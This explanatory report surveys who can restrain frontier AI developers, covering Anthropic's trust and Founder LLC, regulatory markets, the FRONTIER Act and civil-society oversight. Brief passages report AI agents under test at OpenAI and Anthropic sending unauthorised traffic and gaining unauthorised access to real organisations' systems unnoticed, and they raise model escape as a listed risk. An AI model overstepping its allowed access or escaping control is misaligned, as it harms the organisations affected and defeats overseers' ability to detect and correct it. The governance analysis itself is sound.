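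OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release. This formal power is unusually direct, but when the arrangement began, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a dispute between the two boards would largely have involved the same people on both sides.

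Anthropic's arrangements are more elaborate, and it had to disclose them to investors before its shares began trading in November 2026. It did so in the prospectus it filed that October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this lets Anthropic's directors balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and its stated mission of developing AI responsibly. But only stockholders can sue over how the directors strike this balance. Holding $2 million of shares is enough to bring such a case, while members of the public cannot bring one even if a model harms them.

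The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, and the company tries to keep them from having any financial interest in it. The trustees choose new members themselves, and Anthropic has announced that they picked Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release he wanted, the trust would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule him before the launch.

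Even the trust's board majority can lapse if a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from before the listing, found that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie.

Through an entity called Founder LLC, the seven co-founders also own a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides. Four founders can therefore decide any general shareholder vote. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6 percent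 of the votes, Financial Express reports, which brings the seven to about 61 percent if they vote together.

The trust's power depends heavily on whether the founders can also override it. loops found no way for them to do so in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust can restrain the company's leaders only when they are divided or lack staff support.

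| Who at Anthropic | What they can block | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Any training run or release, in daily practice | The board can dismiss him |
| Safety staff | Nothing on their own authority | Executives make the formal decision |
| Board of directors | Any major decision, if a majority agrees | It relies on managers for information |
| Safety and risk committee | Whatever the full board lets it decide | It had two members at the time of the filing |
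| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The appointment of most directors | It cannot stop a release itself |
| Founder LLC | Shareholder proposals, unwanted mergers, the other directors | A majority of the founders must agree |
| Strategic investors | New money or services that they have not yet promised | Their special share class has no general vote |
| Public shareholders | Nothing in a general vote that Founder LLC opposes | They can sell, or sue over the directors' duties |

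The two members of the safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in the Trump White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both owed their board seats to the trust. The trust is meant to keep the board independent, but because it elects a majority of the board, stock exchange rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuse it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

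Investors have more influence than their voting rights give them. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) describes a deal in which Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments this large make it difficult for a company to slow down, even if no investor can veto the decision.

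### Three questions about saying no

A list of powers doesn't show whether anyone could use them in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every AI company to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can reject a decision, and who is accountable for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? In their view, a good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested. If no one has used or tested one, the company should admit it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, but the questions are useful despite that interest.

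At Anthropic, the person who can say no is Dario Amodei, who answers to the board. The company's trust has existed since 2023, and the founders' special share came with the listing. In its account of the trust, Anthropic describes the trust's powers but doesn't say how often anyone has used them or how many decisions changed after a challenge. The company switched off two models for all users in June 2026. This showed that it can shut models down, but it acted after a government order, so the shutdown is little evidence of whether an internal objection would succeed. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask whether a refusal would hold if competitors carried on. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

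Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's and has compared the plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank doesn't pay its supervisor, and that the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product. Anthropic's evaluators could only look and report. The paper finds that no laboratory has described who outside the company can stop anything. The government's order in June went further than the companies' documents on this point, but no published plan had specified when the government would issue such an order.

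The question about speed gets the weakest answer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long a model took to build, how long an independent review took, and what the review must settle before the next step can begin, though they admit that a long review can still be a bad one.

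There is already some evidence that companies can miss what their models are doing, and so have no chance to stop it. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed these cases before the search.

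### The organisation that uses the model

Another objection to company leadership is that it favours the wrong organisation. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that the organisation deploying an AI system, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, should have the last word on what the system does in its name, because the deployer knows the circumstances and bears the consequences.

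Suppose a law firm's AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside expert. The developer can train the model to be careful with files, but can't know whether the firm has approved this expert, whether the account is a personal one, or what the client's contract allows. Wang makes the same point about an agent that changes a live computer system or grants someone emergency access, where the facts that matter are also local to the organisation using it. He also finds support in public guidance. Much of the advice in the American, Singaporean and Japanese frameworks is for organisations that use AI, and even the EU, which puts more duties on developers, makes deployers of high-risk systems responsible for oversight and monitoring.

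He accepts that developers should control whether a model is released at all, because they are the first to see dangerous capabilities. His proposal divides authority by type of decision and gives developers the decision that matters most for catastrophic risk. Many deployers are companies too, so the proposal limits the power of AI developers without doing much to limit the power of business.

Wang works for a company and is promoting his own control framework, and the scorecard on which deployers score highest reflects his own judgement. His premise that deployers bear the consequences is only partly true. If a bank's agent wrongly freezes an account, the customer suffers before the bank does. It is also unclear whether deployers are ready for the job. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running. They treat the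 figure as rough, and a seller of control tools commissioned the survey.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the hardest case for Wang's principle. The Pentagon, as the deployer, knew its own operations and would have to answer for them to Congress, so under the principle it should decide each use. But Anthropic's terms had ruled out two kinds of use in advance. One can see that restriction as a condition of access to a powerful model, which Wang would leave largely to the developer, or as a decision about how a customer may act, which he would not leave to the developer. The two sides disagreed about which description should apply, and Wang's principle doesn't settle the question.

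## The case for private regulators under public supervision

Governments can compel AI developers but often lack the staff to evaluate their models, and developers, who can evaluate them, have a stake in the result. Some scholars and legislators would therefore give the daily work of regulation to private firms that a government licenses, checks and can put out of business. These firms would write many of the rules themselves, whereas an ordinary auditor compares a company's conduct with rules that someone else wrote.

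### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out the fullest version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets*, after first circulating it in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate.

In the proposed model, the government first chooses the outcome it wants but leaves the methods open. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. Private firms and non-profits then apply for licences, which requires showing that their way of regulating achieves the outcome. The law requires every developer to buy regulation from a licensed regulator. The developer agrees by contract to follow that regulator's rules, and the government authorises the regulator to impose requirements and collect fines.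 The government keeps checking the results. If one regulator's clients were causing too many self-driving car accidents, for instance, the government could suspend, restrict or revoke that regulator's licence.

Developers can switch regulators, so the regulators compete on price and efficiency. The government requires all of them to achieve the same outcome, which is meant to keep them from competing on leniency. Most of the model's difficulties come from that requirement.

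Hadfield and Clark apply this regulatory approach to the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. If the government did this with Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, it would announce a date by which Larch's developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find ways around their safeguards. Experts at the licensing agency would decide which companies qualify, based on whether their tests justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not help a terrorist group make certain toxins. At first they would judge case by case what counts as high confidence, and they would add more specific requirements as they learned. Hadfield and Clark expect non-profit testing groups to attract donors or investors once developers have to buy these services.

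The market could also cross borders. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusts, so a developer could sign with one regulator and sell in every country that had licensed that regulator. The United States and China would not need to agree on a common standard. This arrangement seems more realistic for facial recognition, the paper's main example here, than for frontier models. A regulator of frontier models would see closely guarded secrets, and neither government is likely to trust a firm that also answers to the other.

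### The two failings it is meant to cure

Hadfield and Clark think that current AI regulation has a technical deficit and a democratic deficit.

The technical deficit is a lack of detail about what a system must do. Western laws require AI to be "fair" or "robust" but set no test as specific as those in Canada's toy safety rules. Under those rules, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. China has gone further than Western countries with a technical standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how this affects the systems' quality and cost.

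Hadfield and Clark doubt it would be enough for a government to hire the engineers it needs, because they think public bodies are bad at the risky investment that new regulatory technology requires. They give little support for this claim, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up to develop safety tests, is at least a partial counterexample.

Most governments have instead left the detail to technical standards bodies, which are private organisations whose committees agree on specifications for an industry. This has not fixed the technical deficit so far. The main international standard for managing AI requires a company to set its own objectives, such as fairness, and to document how it pursues them, so the company still decides what fairness means.

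It also creates the democratic deficit, which is easiest to see in Europe. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards that turn those duties into technical rules. If a system meets an officially recognised standard, regulators presume that it meets the matching part of the law. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but these are harder, so few will choose them. The committee that writes a standard on human oversight therefore largely decides how much oversight the law requires. For general-purpose models, the EU's own AI Office plays a larger role in working out the details.

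Most people on such committees are engineers, and most work for companies that will apply the standards. Charities and small firms may be allowed to take part, but they can rarely pay someone to do it full time. Until recently the public often couldn't read the finished standards without paying. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 of ISO's AI standards and had to agree not to share them. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that standards must be freely available if EU law uses them as a way to show compliance, but the ruling doesn't give the public a part in writing them.

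Hadfield and Clark don't think more open committees would solve the problem either, because they object to leaving questions of value to engineers at all. Elsewhere in the economy, for example, legislators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination. They accept that private standards worked well for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions on riverboats.

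The democratic deficit may matter somewhat less for the catastrophic risks that most concern frontier regulation, such as biological weapons, because nearly everyone wants a model to refuse to help terrorists. But a model that refuses more dangerous questions will usually refuse more legitimate ones too, including some from medical researchers. How much useful research to give up for a little more safety is a political choice, and China's government made a choice of this kind when it set its two percentages.

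### Ball's opt-in version

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) borrows much from Hadfield and Clark but makes the system voluntary. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies. Developers could then ask one of these bodies to certify that they meet its safety and security standards, with an audit every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from some tort lawsuits, in which victims of harm claim compensation.

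Suppose a criminal used Larch to empty people's bank accounts. The victims could still sue the criminal, but they could sue Larch's certified developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection covers only misuse by others. If Larch escaped from a test inside the company and stole the money itself, the developer would remain liable. The developer would also remain liable under statutes such as consumer protection law.

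Ball argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes a call. Without some protection from lawsuits, he fears, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write its first safety standards, in whatever order cases arrived. Tort law is also an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half the money reaches the victims. The comparison with telephones is imperfect, as Ball partly concedes, because many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas a developer in his scheme would get it by satisfying a private body it chose.

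The two designs also differ on what the government has to know. Hadfield and Clark want it to define the outcomes from the start, but Ball doubts that it can. In the Hyperdimensional essay *On Private Governance*, he writes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety of an AI system formally, and that governments should generally avoid pursuing objectives they can't define. Private bodies can experiment more freely because they can't imprison people for breaking a rule that turns out to be bad. His commission would therefore look mainly at whether an applicant had the technical skill to do what it proposed. A legislature could set up such a scheme sooner, but the private bodies would decide how safe is safe enough, at least until lawmakers set targets, so Ball's version does less than Hadfield and Clark's to reduce the democratic deficit.

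California considered a similar scheme in 2025. Under SB 813, the attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and developers that met these organizations' standards would have been protected from tort claims over harmful uses of their systems. A committee held the bill back. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the policy group that sponsored the bill.

Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, criticised the approach in *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch. He argued that developers will seek certification only while the threat of lawsuits is unpredictable enough to frighten them, so a state that made its liability law clearer and fairer would undermine its own scheme. He also doubted that lawsuits would deter people who believe their next model will change history, and pointed out that a private body couldn't stop a reckless release.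 He warned that officials who hand regulation to private bodies will lose touch with the technology.

The objection about unpredictable lawsuits applies to Ball's proposal and SB 813, but not to a compulsory market, where developers have to buy regulation whatever the courts do. The warning about officials applies to every version. Hadfield and Clark admit that the government would still need its own technical experts, but they expect it to supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Frontier AI has about as many leading developers as there would be regulators, so the government would not have fewer organizations to supervise.

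Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recommends a national register of frontier models alongside regulatory markets. The register would answer some of Leicht's concerns by giving the government its own source of knowledge about these models and its own means of stopping them. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much compute and what data they used, which tests they ran and what risks they knew about. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so officials could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

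### When strictness pays

A private regulator earns its income from the companies it is supposed to restrain. Whether it can afford to be strict depends on three quantities: *p*, the chance that leniency will cost it its licence; *V*, the value of the licence, meaning all the profit it expects to make by keeping it; and *G*, what it gains by being lenient. Strictness pays only if

*p* × *V* > *G*

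As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator's licence is worth $100 million. If the regulator is lenient with a client, the government has a 20 percent chance of finding out and revoking the licence, so leniency has an expected cost of $20 million. One client threatens to switch to another regulator unless this one overlooks a weak safeguard.

| Invented figures | Ten equal clients | One client supplies 70% of profit |
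|---|---|---|
| Value of the licence | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing it through leniency | 20% | 20% |
| Expected cost of leniency | $20 million | $20 million |
| Loss if the client leaves | $10 million | $70 million |
| More profitable choice | Strictness | Leniency |

A more valuable licence would not make the second regulator strict. If the client is certain to leave, the regulator loses that client's share of *V*, so *V* appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out. The regulator therefore gains from being strict only if the chance of losing the licence is greater than the client's share of the profit. For the second regulator, the government would have to catch and punish leniency more than 70 percent of the time.

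Frontier AI is a bad market by this measure. Suppose the five leading developers bought equal amounts of regulation and their regulators had no other clients. A single regulator serving all five would get 20 percent of its profit from each, and one serving two would get 50 percent from each. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition will be hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a type of AI. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easier for clients to switch regulators. Both changes help competition, but they also make a client's threat to leave more serious. A regulator would be less vulnerable to such threats if it had plenty of other work, such as testing AI for banks and hospitals.

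The threat also depends on whether the client can switch to a more lenient regulator. If the chance that the dominant client would leave were only 25 percent, the expected loss would fall from $70 million to $17.5 million, and strictness would again be more profitable. Regulators can therefore stay strict more easily when their competitors are strict too, and one lenient competitor can weaken them all. A fine could also help, but in the original example it would have to exceed $250 million on top of the lost licence, which a firm of that size probably couldn't pay.

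Ball proposes a cleverer remedy, in which all of a private body's clients would lose their protection from lawsuits if the commission revoked its licence. A body that went easy on one developer would give its other clients a reason to leave, so it would have more to lose from leniency. But the punishment is so broad that a commission might hesitate to use it. Revoking the licence of a body that certified both OpenAI and Google would expose both companies to lawsuits, even if only one had misbehaved. If everyone expects the commission to hesitate, *p* falls and the remedy stops working. Kruck's study found that financial regulators came to depend on credit rating agencies in a similar way.

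Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, because the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no public body formally oversaw them before the 2008 crisis. Their other example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and inspectors had repeatedly reported before the fatal crashes that oversight was inadequate. In both cases, the companies had little reason to expect punishment for lax work.

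The inequality leaves out reputation and conviction. Many people who evaluate AI models took up the work because they worry about the risks, and they may be stricter than their financial incentives alone would make them. A law that relies on their strictness will work only as long as such people run the licensed firms.

### The proposals of 2026

The FRONTIER Act is the bill in Congress that comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's model. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

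According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The spending test would cover a company that invests heavily before it sells much, but a laboratory with no product could still fall below the revenue threshold. The bill also keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, so Larch, with 6 × 10^25, would not qualify.

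Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it, according to BillTrack50. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to check AI developers' safety practices. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), these organisations would assess whether a developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass the yearly audit but should fail this assessment.

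If the Commerce Department's regulations define what is acceptable, the bill will follow Hadfield and Clark's division of labour, in which government sets the goals and private bodies choose the methods. Leaving that decision to each verifier would reproduce the democratic deficit, with a different set of private experts deciding what is acceptable.

The June draft would have had licensed auditors visit large developers every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill would require fewer audits of most large developers but continuing assessment of the biggest.

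Third-party audits have support from people who disagree about much else. OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates favoured such audits, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The harder question is whether to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal one, as the July bill would.

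Trahan began rewriting the bill in November. Politico reported that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also expand the reporting of safety incidents and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would be easier under the new Democratic majority in January, but she would have to reintroduce the bill.

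Anthropic's draft bill gives private evaluators a narrower task. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, they would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The listed risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control, provided the harm would reach the thresholds of deaths, injuries or damage described earlier. After receiving a report, the department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

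The draft would also bar any other part of the federal government from suspending a model. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders as well as the public from dangerous models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would apparently have had to persuade a judge before making Anthropic suspend its two models in June 2026.

Laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but a dissatisfied laboratory could still switch evaluators, just as the hypothetical regulator's clients could leave. The evaluator's reason to be strict would depend on whether the Commerce Department could remove it from the register, and how likely the department was to do so.

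| Proposal | Private body's task | Consequences for developers | State laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yearly audits; continuing assessment of the largest developers by licensed verifiers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Replaces state frontier safety laws | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, November rewrite | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | No change reported | Overrides only weaker laws | In draft, without Obernolte's support |
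| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation; report of imminent risk within 72 hours | A judge can suspend the model | Overrides some, including California's | Not introduced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not yet set out | No effect | Planned |

### The Standards Authority and FINRA

The last proposal in the table needs no law. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

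Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They provisionally called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* reported that the companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about becoming chief executive.

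The companies had not announced a launch by early December but were still within their timetable. Outside auditors are due under the White House accord by the end of the month, and they will probably start work before the Standards Authority exists to certify them.

The new body would lack the binding authority that makes FINRA a regulator. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it oversees, but federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, so a broker that ignores it can lose its business. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, which reviews its rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

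Industry would fund the planned Standards Authority, which would write rules, but membership would be voluntary and no government agency would supervise it. A developer that disliked a rule could leave, and xAI and Meta are not among the founders. Membership might still matter if large customers or insurers demanded it. The companies are only partly to blame for the lack of supervision. Stan reports that they first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

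Government supervision would also help the companies with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Ball warns that frontier developers risk violating that law if they share safety information directly, and he thinks they need a government or private intermediary. Competitors may generally write safety standards together, but they can be liable if they use a standard to keep rivals out. In 1982, the Supreme Court held an association of mechanical engineers liable after committee members with ties to one manufacturer used the association's boiler code to portray a rival's safety device as dangerous.

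Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A rule that every model must pass a test would be fairly easy to defend against this charge if smaller companies could take it on equal terms. An agreement among the three founders to delay their next models would be much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they offer customers. Courts have given securities self-regulators some immunity from antitrust law where the SEC supervises them. A Standards Authority that no agency supervises could not count on the same treatment. Unless Congress grants them an exemption, its founders may therefore avoid the rules that would slow them down most.

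## The case for civil society as a counterweight

The first three views would leave the main decisions to officials, executives or licensed regulators. People who hold the fourth view don't trust governments or companies to restrain themselves or each other. They want groups independent of both to have a recognised role in decisions about AI, with powers beyond the right to be heard.

A founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, makes the case for civil society as a counterweight in Just Security. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* argues that companies enforce their own rules when it is convenient and governments regulate when it suits them politically. Many people praised Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon certain uses of its models, then learned that the US military had already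 used one in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Governments can also use public protection as a cover for censorship. Gabon's authorities, for example, suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue in *Civil Society* that competition between states discourages strict regulation of AI firms. Governments want economic growth and depend on companies for expertise, so each is tempted to go easy on the firms, even though many countries would be better off under common rules. In game theory, players can be stuck in a bad equilibrium because none of them gains by changing course alone. One way out is to bring in other players, and Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro think civil society could be one.

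Civil society can change the outcome only if it can change what governments and companies stand to gain or lose. Supporters of giving it a larger role cite the Third Estate of 1789, which represented at least 97 percent of the French population but had one vote against two for the clergy and the nobility. It still won a declaration of rights and a constitution. The Third Estate had the support of a large population, and its delegates were elected. A campaign group today may have neither advantage, so supporters need to explain why a company would give way to it and what would entitle it to be obeyed.

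### Who may decide on behalf of others

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal discuss who is entitled to a say in governing AI. They start from a common definition, on which governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say on equal terms. For AI, this means that those people should choose the goals of governance together. A rule isn't democratic just because it works well, even if it prevents a disaster. Companies that talk about "democratising" AI often just mean making it available to more people.

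Erman and Furendal distinguish democratic agents from agents of democracy. A democratic agent decides on policies or laws on behalf of people who have authorised it to do so. The authorisation can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when elected governments appoint members of the European Commission. An agent of democracy has no such authority, but its work strengthens democratic values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion. Their example is AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that presses for automated decisions to respect human rights.

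Suppose a patients' group finds that Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, gives dangerous medical advice in Bengali. The group acts as an agent of democracy when it publishes its tests. If it could also order the developer to withdraw Larch until the advice improved, it would be deciding for everyone who relies on the model, and it would need authorization to do so.

Non-state actors can have moral, epistemic and market authority without any mandate to decide for others. Moral authority comes from promoting goals that people generally see as good, epistemic authority from a reputation as a reliable judge of what is known, and market authority from economic weight. AI companies have epistemic and market authority. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish research that regulators rely on, and Microsoft gained influence over AI's development by investing in OpenAI.

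A company is not a democratic agent, because nobody has authorised it to decide for others. When it helps write regulations, it represents only itself. Erman and Furendal add that even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would fall short, since its authority would not come from the right source. A company can still act as an agent of democracy if its public commitments are more than "ethics washing" to win over customers. This may make later democratisation easier, but it doesn't give the company a right to decide.

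States can create such a right by delegating authority. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply the laws of war. Erman and Furendal observe that states typically delegate this way to civil society groups with moral authority, and they call the prospects for companies "bleak".

This last step is weaker than the rest. Governments have delegated to businesses before, including the private firms that checked carbon-offset projects under the Kyoto Protocol. If Congress licensed a commercial firm to verify AI developers' safety practices, that firm would seem to have indirect authorisation, even if it made a profit. Erman and Furendal would need a further reason to deny profit-making bodies a mandate. Their analysis also helps civil society less than it may first appear, because most campaign groups have no more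 authorisation than OpenAI does. Their moral authority makes these groups better candidates for a future mandate, but it doesn't entitle them to decide anything now.

### Three roles from RAND

In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) examine what groups outside government could usefully do, not what they are entitled to do. Their study for RAND, an American research institute, appeared in June. They reviewed earlier literature, interviewed people in business and civil society, and observed five tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. They conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, and propose three roles for business and civil society.

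| Role | Who would take it on | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Managing technical and operational risks | Developers, cloud providers, organisations that deploy AI | Set up separate risk teams with formal ways to escalate concerns; smaller firms could list their uses of AI and name a responsible executive |
| Shaping incentives for safety | Large purchasers, investors, insurers, industry consortia | Make safety a condition in procurement and investment decisions |
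| Supporting social stability and public trust | Employers, unions, charities, professional bodies, community organisations | Retrain workers, prepare for local shocks, explain AI's risks and benefits credibly |

Civil society appears mainly in the last row, which covers coping with AI's effects. Businesses have most of the tasks in the first two rows, which are the ones that would restrain developers. A union could retrain its members without having any say in whether a company releases the model that replaces them. Such work is useful, but it would make civil society more of a partner to companies and governments than a counterweight.

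Interviews and exercises are good for finding options that planners have missed and places where people assume someone else will act. Bae (2020), in *How Can Wargaming Improve Government Response to Catastrophic Events?*, says that such games let people question assumptions and learn from mistakes, but may not predict the future. A game can't show how often an insurer would really turn away a reckless developer, because a player who does so loses no income. The interviewees also had some reason to think well of their own sectors. The study is therefore decent evidence that the three roles are plausible, but offers very little evidence about how much they would reduce risk.

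Rehearsing the right crisis may not help much either. The year before COVID-19, US agencies role-played a pandemic spreading from China, and months before Katrina, they role-played a hurricane striking New Orleans. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022) uses both cases to argue that such exercises too often fail to improve readiness significantly. Girven describes the goal of RAND's wider series of AI games as "not prediction but preparedness", which is sensible but hard to check before a crisis comes.

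An earlier RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, is stronger evidence that outside help is needed than that outsiders can provide it. Researchers questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts had little optimism about most legal and policy measures and grew more sceptical over the rounds. The researchers concluded that progress might depend on state laws and voluntary action because broad federal action was unlikely in the near term.

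### Layered oversight and Meta's board

The Just Security essay proposes several layers of oversight instead of a single new institution. Independent boards, civil society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" would together act as counterweights to companies and states. For Larch, a university laboratory might discover the bad medical advice, a watchdog might publicise it, and a user council might explain what it meant for patients. A board could then issue a ruling that bound the developer, which the other layers could not do.

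Meta's Oversight Board is the only real test of this idea so far. It took its first cases in October 2020 and has 21 members from around the world. Its decisions on whether a post stays up are binding, but Meta only has to respond publicly to its broader recommendations. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies*, the Board can write a policy opinion only when Meta asks for one. Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back committed money because it dislikes a decision.

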